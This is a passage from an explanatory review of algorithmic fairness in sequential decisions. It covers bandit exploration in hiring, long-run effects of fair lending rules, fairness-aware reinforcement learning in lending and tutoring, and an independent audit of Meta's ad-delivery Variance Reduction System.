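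The app quickly learns how long the top bridge takes, because almost everyone uses it. An upper confidence bound rule therefore tends to send the 25 drivers over the bottom bridge to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, they would do better with an app that served only the minority, because it would have less data on the top bridge and would send them there. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps them. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the minority the better of these two results.

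The proof is about how losses grow with the number of drivers, and the losses are tiny. With a million drivers, 2,500 have a choice, and the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these drivers can lose at most 2.5 points in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call a similar example "somewhat pathological" because the harm disappears if the system runs for long enough.

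Their own result is more troubling because it holds in the long run. Suppose two groups of patients can both take an old drug that doctors know little about. The old drug actually scores 0.5, while group A's alternative scores 0.6 and group B's scores 0.8. Each test of the old drug therefore loses 0.1 for a patient in group A and 0.3 for a patient in group B. Group A also needs nine times as many tests, because it is harder to tell 0.5 from 0.6 than from 0.8. If group B needs 100 tests on its own, group A needs 900, and those 900 would be enough for both groups.

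| Who does the testing | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each group learns separately | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Group A does all 900 tests | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Group A does 850 and group B does 50 | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Total loss is lowest when group A does all the testing. Group A then gains nothing from sharing data, even though it already has the worse treatment. Baek and Farias prove that this happens under every policy that minimises long-run total loss, provided one group's best option is worse than every other group's.

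A standard upper confidence bound rule produces this outcome without any instruction to treat the groups differently. The old drug's optimistic score rises slowly while nobody takes it. When the score passes 0.6, the rule gives the drug to someone in group A, and the new data push the score down again. The score therefore almost never reaches 0.8, the level at which the rule would give the drug to someone in group B.

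The last row of the table shows Baek and Farias's solution, which comes from bargaining theory. It maximises the product of the groups' gains compared with learning separately. Here group A gains 5 and group B gains 15, and the total loss is 10 points above the minimum. In a test on real dosing data for warfarin, a blood thinner, the solution spread the benefits more evenly across races and age groups with only a small increase in total loss.

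A system can sometimes avoid deliberate exploration. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if people's features vary enough at random, a rule that always picks the best-looking option will learn almost as well as any other. The majority's presence then does the minority almost no harm. But the proof requires some random variation in every feature, and many facts in a job application are yes-or-no, such as whether someone has a master's degree.

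### Guarantees for groups

The upper confidence bound rule does not guarantee any group a share of the opportunities, but a designer can add such a guarantee. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) considers two versions, choosing each group equally often or in proportion to its size. The simplest method is to pick a group at random and then the best applicant within it. However much the system has learned, this method wastes opportunities whenever the best applicants are in the group that wasn't picked.

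Their alternative tries to correct the reward. In their example, a lender won't see the final repayments until much later, so it learns from down payments, which are biased against one group. The algorithm estimates how much lower the rewards are for that group and adds the difference back. In the simplest case, if the average reward is 0.4 for that group and 0.5 for the other, it adds 0.1 to the estimate for everyone in the group with the lower average.

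This addresses the problem that the exploring algorithm in the hiring study could not solve, but only by assuming that the two groups are equally good on average. If they are not, the algorithm will overcorrect, as reweighting does.

A designer can also explore by gathering more information before making a decision. *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (Schumann, Counts and colleagues, 2019) studied admissions to a large American graduate programme in computer science. Its algorithm selects which applications get another quick review and which get a more time-consuming interview, concentrating on applicants whose evaluations are uncertain and could change the final selection. In simulations with real admissions data, it increased diversity by gender and region of origin with little loss in student quality, using about the same resources as the existing process.

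### Trials with real applicants

Li and colleagues found no reports of employers using bandit algorithms, and recent large trials of AI in hiring have tested other uses. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. Human recruiters made all the decisions, and AI interviews led to 12% more job offers.

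*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared AI video interviews with ordinary CV screening for about 37,000 applicants for junior developer jobs. Of the candidates selected through AI interviews, 54% passed the final interview with a human, compared with 34% of those selected through CV screening. The AI system tended to select younger applicants with fewer credentials. Li and colleagues hoped exploration would have a similar effect, but here it came from collecting better information about everyone rather than from a bonus for uncertainty.

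The closest real test of exploration is an older lending experiment. *Expanding Credit Access* describes a South African lender that encouraged its loan officers to approve a random selection of applicants it would normally have narrowly rejected. Over the next one to two years, the loans significantly benefited borrowers on a wide range of measures. There was also some evidence that the lender profited from these loans, which suggests that its old rules had been turning away good customers.

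## Systems that plan for long-run effects on groups

The South African lender learned about applicants it usually rejected, but its loans also changed those people's lives, as credit decisions often do. Repaying a loan builds a borrower's credit history, and defaulting damages it. A rule that treats two groups equally today can therefore leave one of them worse off in a few years.

### How equal lending can lower credit scores

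Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that sets a credit score threshold for each of two groups. In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after a repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p)

A loan helps the borrower on average only when the chance of repayment is above 67%. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when that chance is above 80%. A loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying would therefore help the borrower on average but lose the bank money.

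Suppose group A has 1,000 people. The chance of repayment is 90% for 200 of them, 70% for another 200, 40% for 300 and 20% for the last 300. The bank approves the safest applicants first, and people without a loan keep their old scores.

| Share of group A approved | Average change in group A's score |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | −6.0 |

Liu and colleagues call these outcomes improvement (above zero), stagnation (zero) and decline (below zero). A bank that only maximises profit would approve 20% of the group. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never causes a decline if its limit is stricter than the borrowers' own, as it is here. But it can produce less improvement than is possible.

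Now suppose group B has 9,000 people, of whom 70% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance. Under demographic parity, turning away good borrowers in the large group would cost the bank more than making bad loans in the small one, so the bank approves 70% of each group, and group A's average score falls by 6 points. Under equal opportunity, the bank approves 65% of group A, and the group's average score falls by 3 points. But if group B had only 2,000 people, the bank would approve 40% of group A under either rule, which is the best rate for group A.

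Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies caused a decline, because the bank already lent so cautiously. Liu and colleagues also prove that equal opportunity can give a disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximisation would.

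In this model, the case for a fairness rule is stronger when historical bias has led the bank to underestimate a group's chance of repaying. If the 300 people with an estimated 40% chance of repaying really had a 70% chance, approving 70% of group A would raise its average score by about 14 points instead of lowering it by 6.

The bank could instead aim directly to raise the disadvantaged group's scores while limiting lost profit. In the example with 9,000 people in group B, lending to the 200 people with a 70% chance of repaying would cost the bank about 3% of its profit. Demographic parity would cost about 22% and do harm. But the bank can make this choice only if it knows how loans affect people.

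### Fairness at every step

Liu and colleagues modeled one round of lending. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds. In one simulation, each decision changed the population that later applicants came from. D'Amour and colleagues found that a lender can meet a fairness condition in every round without being fair in the long run. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) describe and build on this work in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*.

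A lender can approve creditworthy applicants from two groups at equal rates each year but at unequal rates overall. Suppose it approves 50% of the creditworthy applicants in each group in the first year and 80% in the second. Group A has 100 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the lender approves 72.5% of group A's creditworthy applicants and 57.5% of group B's.

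In simulations on credit data, *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) found that demographic parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. The best rule depended on the task and the starting conditions.

More recently, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines when extra fairness would benefit the lender too. It compares policies that give different weights to fairness, after each has changed the population it serves. If accepting disadvantaged applicants who are just at the lender's break-even point makes them less costly to the lender later than rejecting them would, a policy with too little weight on fairness is worse for both sides than a fairer one. This holds when the fairness rule never lowers any group's acceptance rate. If the rule can lower the advantaged group's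 rate, the lender's gain on one group must also outweigh its loss on the other.

The lender can gain even when borrowers become worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when the lender's loss measures accuracy, that loss can fall because people have become less creditworthy. For example, a default can turn a borderline applicant into an obvious rejection, who is easier to classify correctly.

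### Planning with a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem like this as a Markov decision process. In lending, it has five parts:

- The state is the situation now, such as the applicant's credit score and group.
- The action is to approve or reject.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. A score might rise after a repayment and fall after a default.
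- The reward is a number for each step, such as the change in the bank's cash.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected value of:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying has an expected value of −0.25, so a lender that considers one loan at a time will refuse. But if repaying would raise the applicant's chance to 95% next year, a second loan would be worth 0.75. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two loans together are worth −0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about +0.26, so a lender that plans ahead will approve the first one.

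This calculation ignores groups, but it favours any group with many applicants just below the usual threshold.

### Fairness in the reward, or as a constraint

The simplest way to make such a system account for disparities is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as profit − λ × gap. The designer has to choose the weight λ in advance, as with the penalty that Wick and colleagues added to a predictor's training. If λ is too large, the system may avoid the penalty by hardly lending at all.

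The designer could instead set a limit, so that the system maximises profit while keeping the gap below, say, 5 percentage points. Special algorithms exist for such constraints, but Yu and colleagues say that these can take much longer to train and that the resulting policies may still exceed the limit.

Their own method changes the signal from which the system learns. A standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the system would expect on average in that state. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. Yu and colleagues adjust the advantage A as follows:

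adjusted advantage = β₀A + β₁ × min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂ × min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁)

Δₜ is the gap between groups now, Δₜ₊₁ is the gap after the action, and ω is the largest gap the designer will tolerate. β₁ is the weight on a penalty for exceeding that limit. β₂ is the weight on a second penalty, which applies only above the limit and only if the gap grows after the action.

Suppose A is 0.12, ω is 0.05, the gap is 0.15 and all the weights are 1. If the gap grows to 0.18, the adjusted advantage is 0.12 − 0.10 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the system will take that action less often. If the gap shrinks to 0.12, the adjusted advantage is +0.02, and the system will take it more often. Only the β₂ term differs between actions here, because the β₁ penalty is the same whatever the system does in that state.

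Yu and colleagues tested the method in three simulators, comparing it with ordinary PPO, PPO with a penalty in the reward, a constrained algorithm and simple hand-designed rules.

- **Finding incidents.** The system divides six units of attention among several sites. Incidents become rarer at sites that get attention and more common at the others. With five sites, the new method and the reward penalty performed about equally well. With ten sites, the new method earned more than the reward penalty and was fairer, while the performance of the simple rule collapsed.
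- **Lending.** The simple rule that enforced equal opportunity was the fairest, but it had exact information about everyone's chance of repaying. The new method had to learn from experience. It earned more and was nearly as fair. The constrained algorithm was fair but made no profit.
- **Vaccination.** The system gives out one vaccine at a time in a social network with two communities. The new method was no better than a penalty in the reward.

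In the lending test, most of the learners with a fairness goal made more profit than the one trained for profit alone. Yu and colleagues point out that these learners made more loans. But the profit-only learner could have adopted the same policy, so it probably failed to find the most profitable one. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training is difficult than that fairness goals increase profit.

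The researchers say their method avoids having to design a reward that balances profit against fairness. That is only partly true, because someone still has to choose ω and the three weights.

### Fairness as merit

Jabbari and colleagues proposed a different definition of fairness in 2017. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* that it forbids a system from preferring one action to another unless the preferred action leads to a higher reward, including future reward. For example, an employer's system could not favour one candidate over another unless hiring the favoured candidate would be better in the long run.

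A system that has to follow this rule while learning must choose between actions with equal probability until it knows which is better. Suppose a large reward comes only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A system that chooses at random will reach the reward about once in a million attempts, and each additional choice doubles the number of attempts needed. Learning time can therefore grow exponentially, which makes exact fairness of this kind impractical in large problems.

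The definition also depends on whose reward it uses. Cimpean and colleagues object that a reward for the company may not match what is fair to applicants. Lear and Zhang (2025) add in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* that the definition does not account for demographic groups.

FAReL treats performance and several kinds of fairness as separate objectives. It learns a range of policies with different trade-offs, so people can compare them before choosing one. Its hiring simulator generates applicants from statistics on the Belgian population. The system receives one applicant at a time, together with the current team, and decides whether to hire. Each applicant has a score from −1 to 1 for how much they would improve the company, and hiring counts as correct if the score is at least 0.5.

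Cimpean and colleagues report that the framework produced fairer policies with only a small loss of performance. They also found that fairness between groups does not guarantee fairness between similar individuals, or vice versa.

The score is a weighted sum that reflects the company's preferences. If those preferences are unfair, they will distort both the reward and the simulator's definition of a qualified applicant.

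### Gaps that a lender cannot see

The simulators above can show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A real lender never finds out, because it observes repayment only for applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose it approves 90 of the 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B. The true gap in equal opportunity is 60 percentage points. But if the lender calculates the approval rate among people known to repay, it will get 100% in both groups and a gap of zero, since it approved all of them.

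Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this always happens with equal opportunity. Their solution, SELLF, adds three things to PPO:

1. A second model predicts the missing outcomes. It learns from everyone the system has ever accepted, with extra weight on people who resemble those it rejects.
2. The system receives a penalty of the kind Yu and colleagues proposed when the estimated gap is more than half the permitted gap. The other half leaves room for errors in the predictions.
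3. A further penalty applies when accepted and rejected people become too different. This encourages the system to accept some people it is unsure about, as the bandit algorithms did.

The researchers tested SELLF in three simulators that started with real data: the 2003 credit scores, the COMPAS records and results from a Brazilian school exam. "Gap" below compares, in percentage points, approval rates among creditworthy people in lending, the accuracy of decisions in bail, and exam pass rates in school admissions. Each system started with a balance of 1,000.

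| | Lending: gap | Lending: balance | Bail: gap | Bail: balance | School: gap | School: balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 38 | 1,625 | 9 | 999 | 15 | 1,220 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, observed outcomes only | 37 | 1,627 | 6 | 839 | 14 | 1,203 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, all outcomes | 5 | 1,157 | 8 | 920 | 12 | 1,069 |
| SELLF | 3 | 1,246 | 5 | 991 | 12 | 1,132 |

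Given only the observed outcomes, the earlier method was hardly fairer than ordinary PPO in lending. SELLF almost closed the gap, but it gained 246 over the starting balance, about 60% less than ordinary PPO's 625. In school admissions, no system got the gap below the target of 5 points.

The bail results are hard to interpret because the reward includes no penalty for detaining people who would not have reoffended. A system that jailed everyone would therefore have kept exactly 1,000, more than any system in the table.

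### Equal gains, equal predictions and equal outcomes

A designer also has to decide which long-run quantity to equalize across groups. Lear and Zhang propose qualification gain parity, which requires people's qualifications to improve by the same average amount in each group over the whole process. They divide a difference in gains between groups into the immediate effect of the system's decisions, the delayed effect of those decisions through people's later circumstances, and a part due only to the environment.

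Suppose one group's average score rises by 10 points under a lender's policy and the other's by 4. If the scores would have risen by 5 and 2 points without any loans, the environment accounts for 3 points of the 6-point gap between the groups' gains, and the lender's decisions account for the other 3. Lear and Zhang find that equal long-run gains need not conflict with benefit fairness, a short-run condition on how much people benefit from a decision.

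However, equal gains do not undo historical bias. If one group starts 100 points behind and both groups gain 20, the first group is still 100 points behind. A system also satisfies the measure if nobody gains anything.

Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, examine another tempting target, making a model *predict* equal results across groups. They study tutoring software, which uses a model of what each student knows to decide what help to give. Developers sometimes remove information about groups from such models. If the groups differ in what they know, the model will then overestimate the students who are behind, and a tutor that directs help to students with low predicted success will give those students less of it.

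The researchers derive the smallest possible increase in the best model's mean squared error when someone removes the average gap from its predictions:

p₀p₁Δ²/R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population, Δ is the predicted gap, and R² measures how well the model's information about students predicts their group. With two equal groups, a gap of 0.1 and an R² of 0.05, the cost is 0.25 × 0.01/0.05, or 0.05. The cost is high when the same facts predict both success and group membership.

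In data from the learning platform Eedi, pupils with a recorded financial disadvantage answered correctly 8 percentage points less often than others. A neural network given no information about who they were predicted a gap of about 5 points. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it rated the correct one as more likely to be correct 72% of the time. Removing the gap from its predictions reduced this to about 64%. Removing information about disadvantage only from the network's internal representation left 61% of the predicted gap, because the network also used the topic of the next question.

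One of the simulated tutors that planned three steps ahead had access to the simulator's equations and was set to maximise average knowledge. It left behind the group that learned less from each unit of help, and when the difference between the groups was large enough, it stopped helping that group. This tutor had no biased labels and a nearly perfect model, so the neglect came from its objective.

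Other objectives also went wrong. The simulator tracked a measure of disparity separate from knowledge. A tutor that forced the predicted gap in this measure to zero reduced the real gap in it, but usually by lowering one group's knowledge. In the main test, the knowledge gap grew from 0.19 to 0.98.

The tutor got the best results when it aimed to narrow the knowledge gap and was not allowed to lower either group's average knowledge. The gap narrowed by 0.10 to 0.18 and both groups gained, though the tutor gave 9% to 14% more help in total. Without that rule, the tutor narrowed the gap by lowering the average knowledge of the group that was ahead. But Hounzinhin and colleagues found that, for the same amount of help, simply giving extra help to the group that was behind worked about as well as the planning system, or better.

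### How much simulations can tell us

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers made assumptions about how people respond to decisions, and different assumptions can reverse the conclusion. In the lending example, if a default lowers a credit score by 75 points instead of 150, approving 70% of group A raises its average score by 13.5 points instead of lowering it by 6. That is more than the 12 points it would gain from a bank that only maximised profit.

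Liu and colleagues argue that predicting the effect of a fairness rule requires a careful model of its outcomes. They note that over long periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's decisions. Their model assumes that a rejection does not affect the applicant's score. Starting a simulator from real credit scores or exam results makes it more realistic, but it does not show how people would react.

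Reinforcement learning systems are also hard to evaluate, because researchers usually test them in the same simulator that trained them. A policy may exploit features of the simulator that the real world lacks. In Yu and colleagues' incident test, the simple rule worked with five sites but failed with ten, which hints at how fragile a policy can be.

Simulations can still disprove the claim that demographic parity always helps the group it should protect, since a single realistic case of harm refutes it. The tutoring results likewise show that removing bias from the model is not enough if the objective neglects a group. Studies of real people are needed to show how often such cases occur.

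Some of that evidence exists, though it concerns simpler interventions. The South African lender's extra loans helped borrowers, so in Liu and colleagues' model it was at a point where more lending brings improvement. The experiment does not show how many more loans the lender could have made before they did harm. Lear and Zhang also cite a 2007 study by Holzer, which found that affirmative action in hiring had positive long-term effects on minority and low-income communities.

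Hounzinhin and colleagues reanalysed 30 randomised experiments with students to see whether choosing between two existing teaching methods could narrow the gap in completion rates between students with different prior achievement. They estimated a change of −0.5 percentage points (margin −1.5 to +0.7), so they could not detect any narrowing. These experiments did not test a system that plans a series of decisions. Meta's advertising system, which uses reinforcement learning to reduce disparities in who sees certain advertisements, comes closer to such a test.

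## Meta's ad delivery under two objectives

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad. The auction favours ads that the person seems likely to act on, for example by clicking. In January 2023 Meta announced a second system, which adjusts the bids for certain ads so that the people who see an ad better match the people who were eligible to see it. Researchers have since tested the system's effect by running the same ads with and without it.

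### How an auction can skew an audience

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will take the action the advertiser wants. Suppose an employer bids $10 per click, and the ad's quality score is 0.05. Meta's models predict a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1.5% chance that a certain woman will. The ad's total value is 0.25 for the man and 0.20 for the woman. If the best rival ad scores 0.22 for both of them, the man sees the job ad and the woman doesn't. As with the cut-off in the hiring example, a small difference in predictions decides who sees the ad. Rival ads vary between auctions, so real audiences are less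 skewed than this.

The employer didn't ask to target men, but the predictions depend on people's past behavior, and women may have clicked less often on ads for this kind of job because few employers used to hire them. Women who don't see the ad can't click on it, so the gap can reinforce itself.

Both an advertiser's targeting and the platform's algorithms can skew an ad's audience, so researchers need a way to separate the two. Imana and colleagues credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with the first test that does this, in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). Researchers run two ads, such as ads for different jobs, at the same time and with the same targeting. If the ads reach different groups, the platform's algorithms must have caused the difference. The 2019 study found audiences skewed by gender and race. Later audits found skews in employment and education ads that may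 violate anti-discrimination law.

In the 2025 audit, an ad for a hair product targeted a list with equal numbers of Black and white people. Without any correction, Meta showed the ad to Black users 60% to 65% of the time. That ad was likely to appeal more to one group, but ads for education, insurance and financial products also had skewed audiences.

### The settlement and its measure of disparity

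Targeting was the first problem to become public. In 2016, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. In 2019, the company settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and limited the targeting options for housing ads, but did not change its delivery algorithms.

In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice brought its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's ad delivery algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics such as race and sex. The two sides settled at once. In the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and develop what became the Variance Reduction System. The penalty was the maximum the law allowed, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

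"Variance" here is not the usual statistical term. It means half the sum of the differences between each group's share of an ad's impressions (the times Meta showed it) and that group's share of the eligible audience. If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the impressions, and women receive 60%, the variance is:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 10% of the impressions from women to men. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

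The eligible audience is all users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. Each user counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw. If 100 eligible men saw 20 ads each and 100 eligible women saw 30 each, the baseline is 40% men and 60% women.

This measure doesn't use clicks or any other label, so biased records of past behaviour can't distort it the way they distort equalised odds. Meta's engineers say it resembles equal opportunity if one regards everyone the advertiser targeted as qualified to see the ad, and demographic parity otherwise.

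The settlement required only a share of housing ads to meet a limit. In January 2023 the two sides agreed that, among housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the variance would be at most 10% for sex in 91.7% of ads and at most 10% for estimated race in 81.0%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says the system would operate on all housing ads.

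### How the system adjusts bids

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, a reinforcement learner whose state has two parts. The first is a list of numbers summarising the user's activity, which Meta builds to predict clicks and which leaves out data on race and gender. The second records which groups the ad has so far reached too rarely or too often, but not by how much.

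In its basic version, the system either raises the bid or leaves it alone. In the job example, multiplying the bid by 1.2 would raise the ad's total value for the woman from 0.20 to 0.23, enough to win. Meta uses a fixed multiplier, which it chose because it would have moved about 40% of housing ads to the top of past auctions. Another version lowers the bid instead of leaving it alone.

The reward is the number of impressions that go to under-served groups minus the number that go to over-served ones. Suppose women are under-served and men are over-served, and the next ten impressions go to seven women and three men. The reward is 7 − 3 = 4.

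The system receives only this total, not which seven people were women. Its neural network must assign each person a value so that the ten values add up to the reward. Over many batches, it learns which kinds of activity tend to go with a positive value. In effect, it learns a proxy for gender, which here helps reduce a disparity instead of preserving one.

Meta trained one controller for gender and another for race, using simulated auctions based on its logs, and their policies stay fixed in use. The system raises a bid only if both controllers choose to raise it. Neither controller plans ahead, because Timmaraju and colleagues treat each user's activity as independent of the system's decisions. Under that assumption, the best policy is to choose the action with the higher immediate reward every time, as in a contextual bandit problem. The design therefore doesn't account for any effect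 that seeing more housing ads might have on what people click later.

Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates it from their surnames and zip codes. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses census data to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each group. Meta assigns someone to a group if the probability is at least 50%.

To protect privacy, Meta also adds random noise to the counts. If seven women saw an ad, the system might record five or eight. Each batch gets fresh noise, so the errors partly cancel out. After 100 batches, the total error is typically ten times as large as after one, but there are 100 times as many impressions. The counts are therefore less reliable for small campaigns.

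In a two-week test on the real platform, the version that could also lower bids reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. If 40% of ads had been above the limit for race, for example, about 18% would have remained above it. In simulation, the reductions were 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and the simulator's imperfect copy of the auction.

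### What the official reviewer checked

The settlement required an independent reviewer to check Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed that Meta met all the targets from January to April 2024. Among housing ads with at least 300 impressions, 94.2% were within the 10% limit for sex, compared with a target of 90.2%. The margin was much smaller for race, with 81.4% of ads within the limit and a target of 80.1%.

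Guidehouse also tested the calculations on artificial data. The results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for estimating race, though Guidehouse considered that threshold reasonable. Meta provided evidence that the privacy noise increased the measured variance on average, so it probably did not help Meta pass.

The agreement let the reviewer request more information and had the court settle disputes over access. In practice, according to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test ads, so it had little means of checking those totals. It received no information about costs.

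### What the independent audit found

Declaring an ad as a housing ad switches the system on, so Imana and colleagues bought identical ads with and without that declaration. They avoided real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare those.

The researchers used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for education, one for insurance and one for financial products. They tested each ad for race and for gender with three audiences, which made 36 pairs of campaigns. Each campaign ran for 24 hours, cost $20 and received at least 1,100 impressions.

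Each audience was drawn from North Carolina's voter records and had 7,500 people from each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta reports where people saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others. They could then infer race from location.

Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance needed much less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system. The data on race came from voter records, so the improvement can't be an artifact of Meta's surname estimates.

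The auditors could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This is partly circular, since those ads will be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. About 43% of the people Meta matched to accounts from the auditors' uploaded lists were Black, close to the estimated baseline of 42%.

The system was much less effective outside housing. Meta had voluntarily extended it to employment and credit ads, so the researchers ran the hair product ad again, declaring it as an employment ad and as a credit ad.

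| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of impressions to Black users | Distance from the 42% baseline, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special category | 60–65% | 18–23 |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 |

Meta had binding targets only for housing, which may explain the difference. But this comparison used a single ad, and real job ads might produce different results.

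On the same budget, the correction also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. In four of the six tests with the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, a result known as levelling down. In another, far fewer people in one group saw the ad, without a similar increase in the other group.

This is unsurprising because the reward measures who receives the impressions, but not how many people see the ad or what the advertiser pays. It also penalizes skew equally in either direction. If a housing ad reached more Black users than the baseline, the system would shift impressions away from them, even if past housing ads had reached too few of them.

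The costs are less certain than the reduction in variance. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so they may have faced different rivals. The system also took a few hours to have an effect, so longer or larger campaigns might have different costs.

### What the target leaves out

Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people the chance to see an ad. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero because each group receives half of the ad's appearances. The researchers recommend measuring the number of people reached instead of the number of appearances.

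The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Since 19% of ads are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, Meta could meet the target while exempting its largest ads. To see how much this might matter, the researchers examined 32,867 political ads, because Meta publishes data on their size. The largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. At the stricter 5% limit, the largest 39% of ads could be exempt, and they received 90.3% of impressions.

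There is no evidence that Meta did this, and the Justice Department's statement that the system covers all housing ads suggests it did not. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the race limit slightly more often than the wider set (82.9% compared with 81.4%), but 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign. The reviewer could settle the question by reporting results separately for large and small campaigns.

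*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system does not address disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics. An ad could reach the right shares of women and of Black users but still miss Black women.

When Meta launched the system, it acknowledged several limits in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023), including the lack of data on race, the delay between measuring an audience and adjusting bids, and the difficulty of pursuing several goals at once. It also described the choice of baseline as an open question.

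### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method. They split $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In most of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group they measured, at a lower cost per person. Reducing disparities therefore did not require the losses seen under Meta's system.

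Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Housing advertisers also can't target by race or gender, so Meta would have to split the budget for them using its own estimates of who belongs to each group. Meta would then be using group membership openly, which its system was built to avoid, and the number of campaigns would multiply with each added characteristic. The researchers offer the method only as evidence that better designs exist. They also suggest letting users turn off personalised ranking for housing, job and credit ads, which would remove the original source of the skew.

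### What happened in 2026

The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, although either side could ask the court to end it sooner. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists reviewer's reports only up to December 2024.

Some related rules were still in force in 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May, requires advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial ads and limits how they can target them. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, recorded the declaration rule in July, after the settlement was due to end, and found Meta's help page on these categories still online in September.

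These rules are weak evidence that the bid adjustments continue, because Meta introduced them in 2019, more than three years before the Variance Reduction System. None of these pages mentions the system, so it is unclear whether Meta kept it running after the court's oversight was due to end. New paired campaigns could help show whether it did, without Meta's cooperation.

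## Language-model agents, alone and in teams

Meta's system had one narrow task and a reward that measured its success. A language-model agent gets its task in ordinary language, such as "choose whom to interview", and nobody specifies how much each fact about a person should count. The most common bias tests for language models score their answers to questions, but a model that answers questions fairly might still make biased decisions. A team of models might be fairer or less fair than its members, and the earlier arguments about goals give reasons to expect either.

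### Answers and actions

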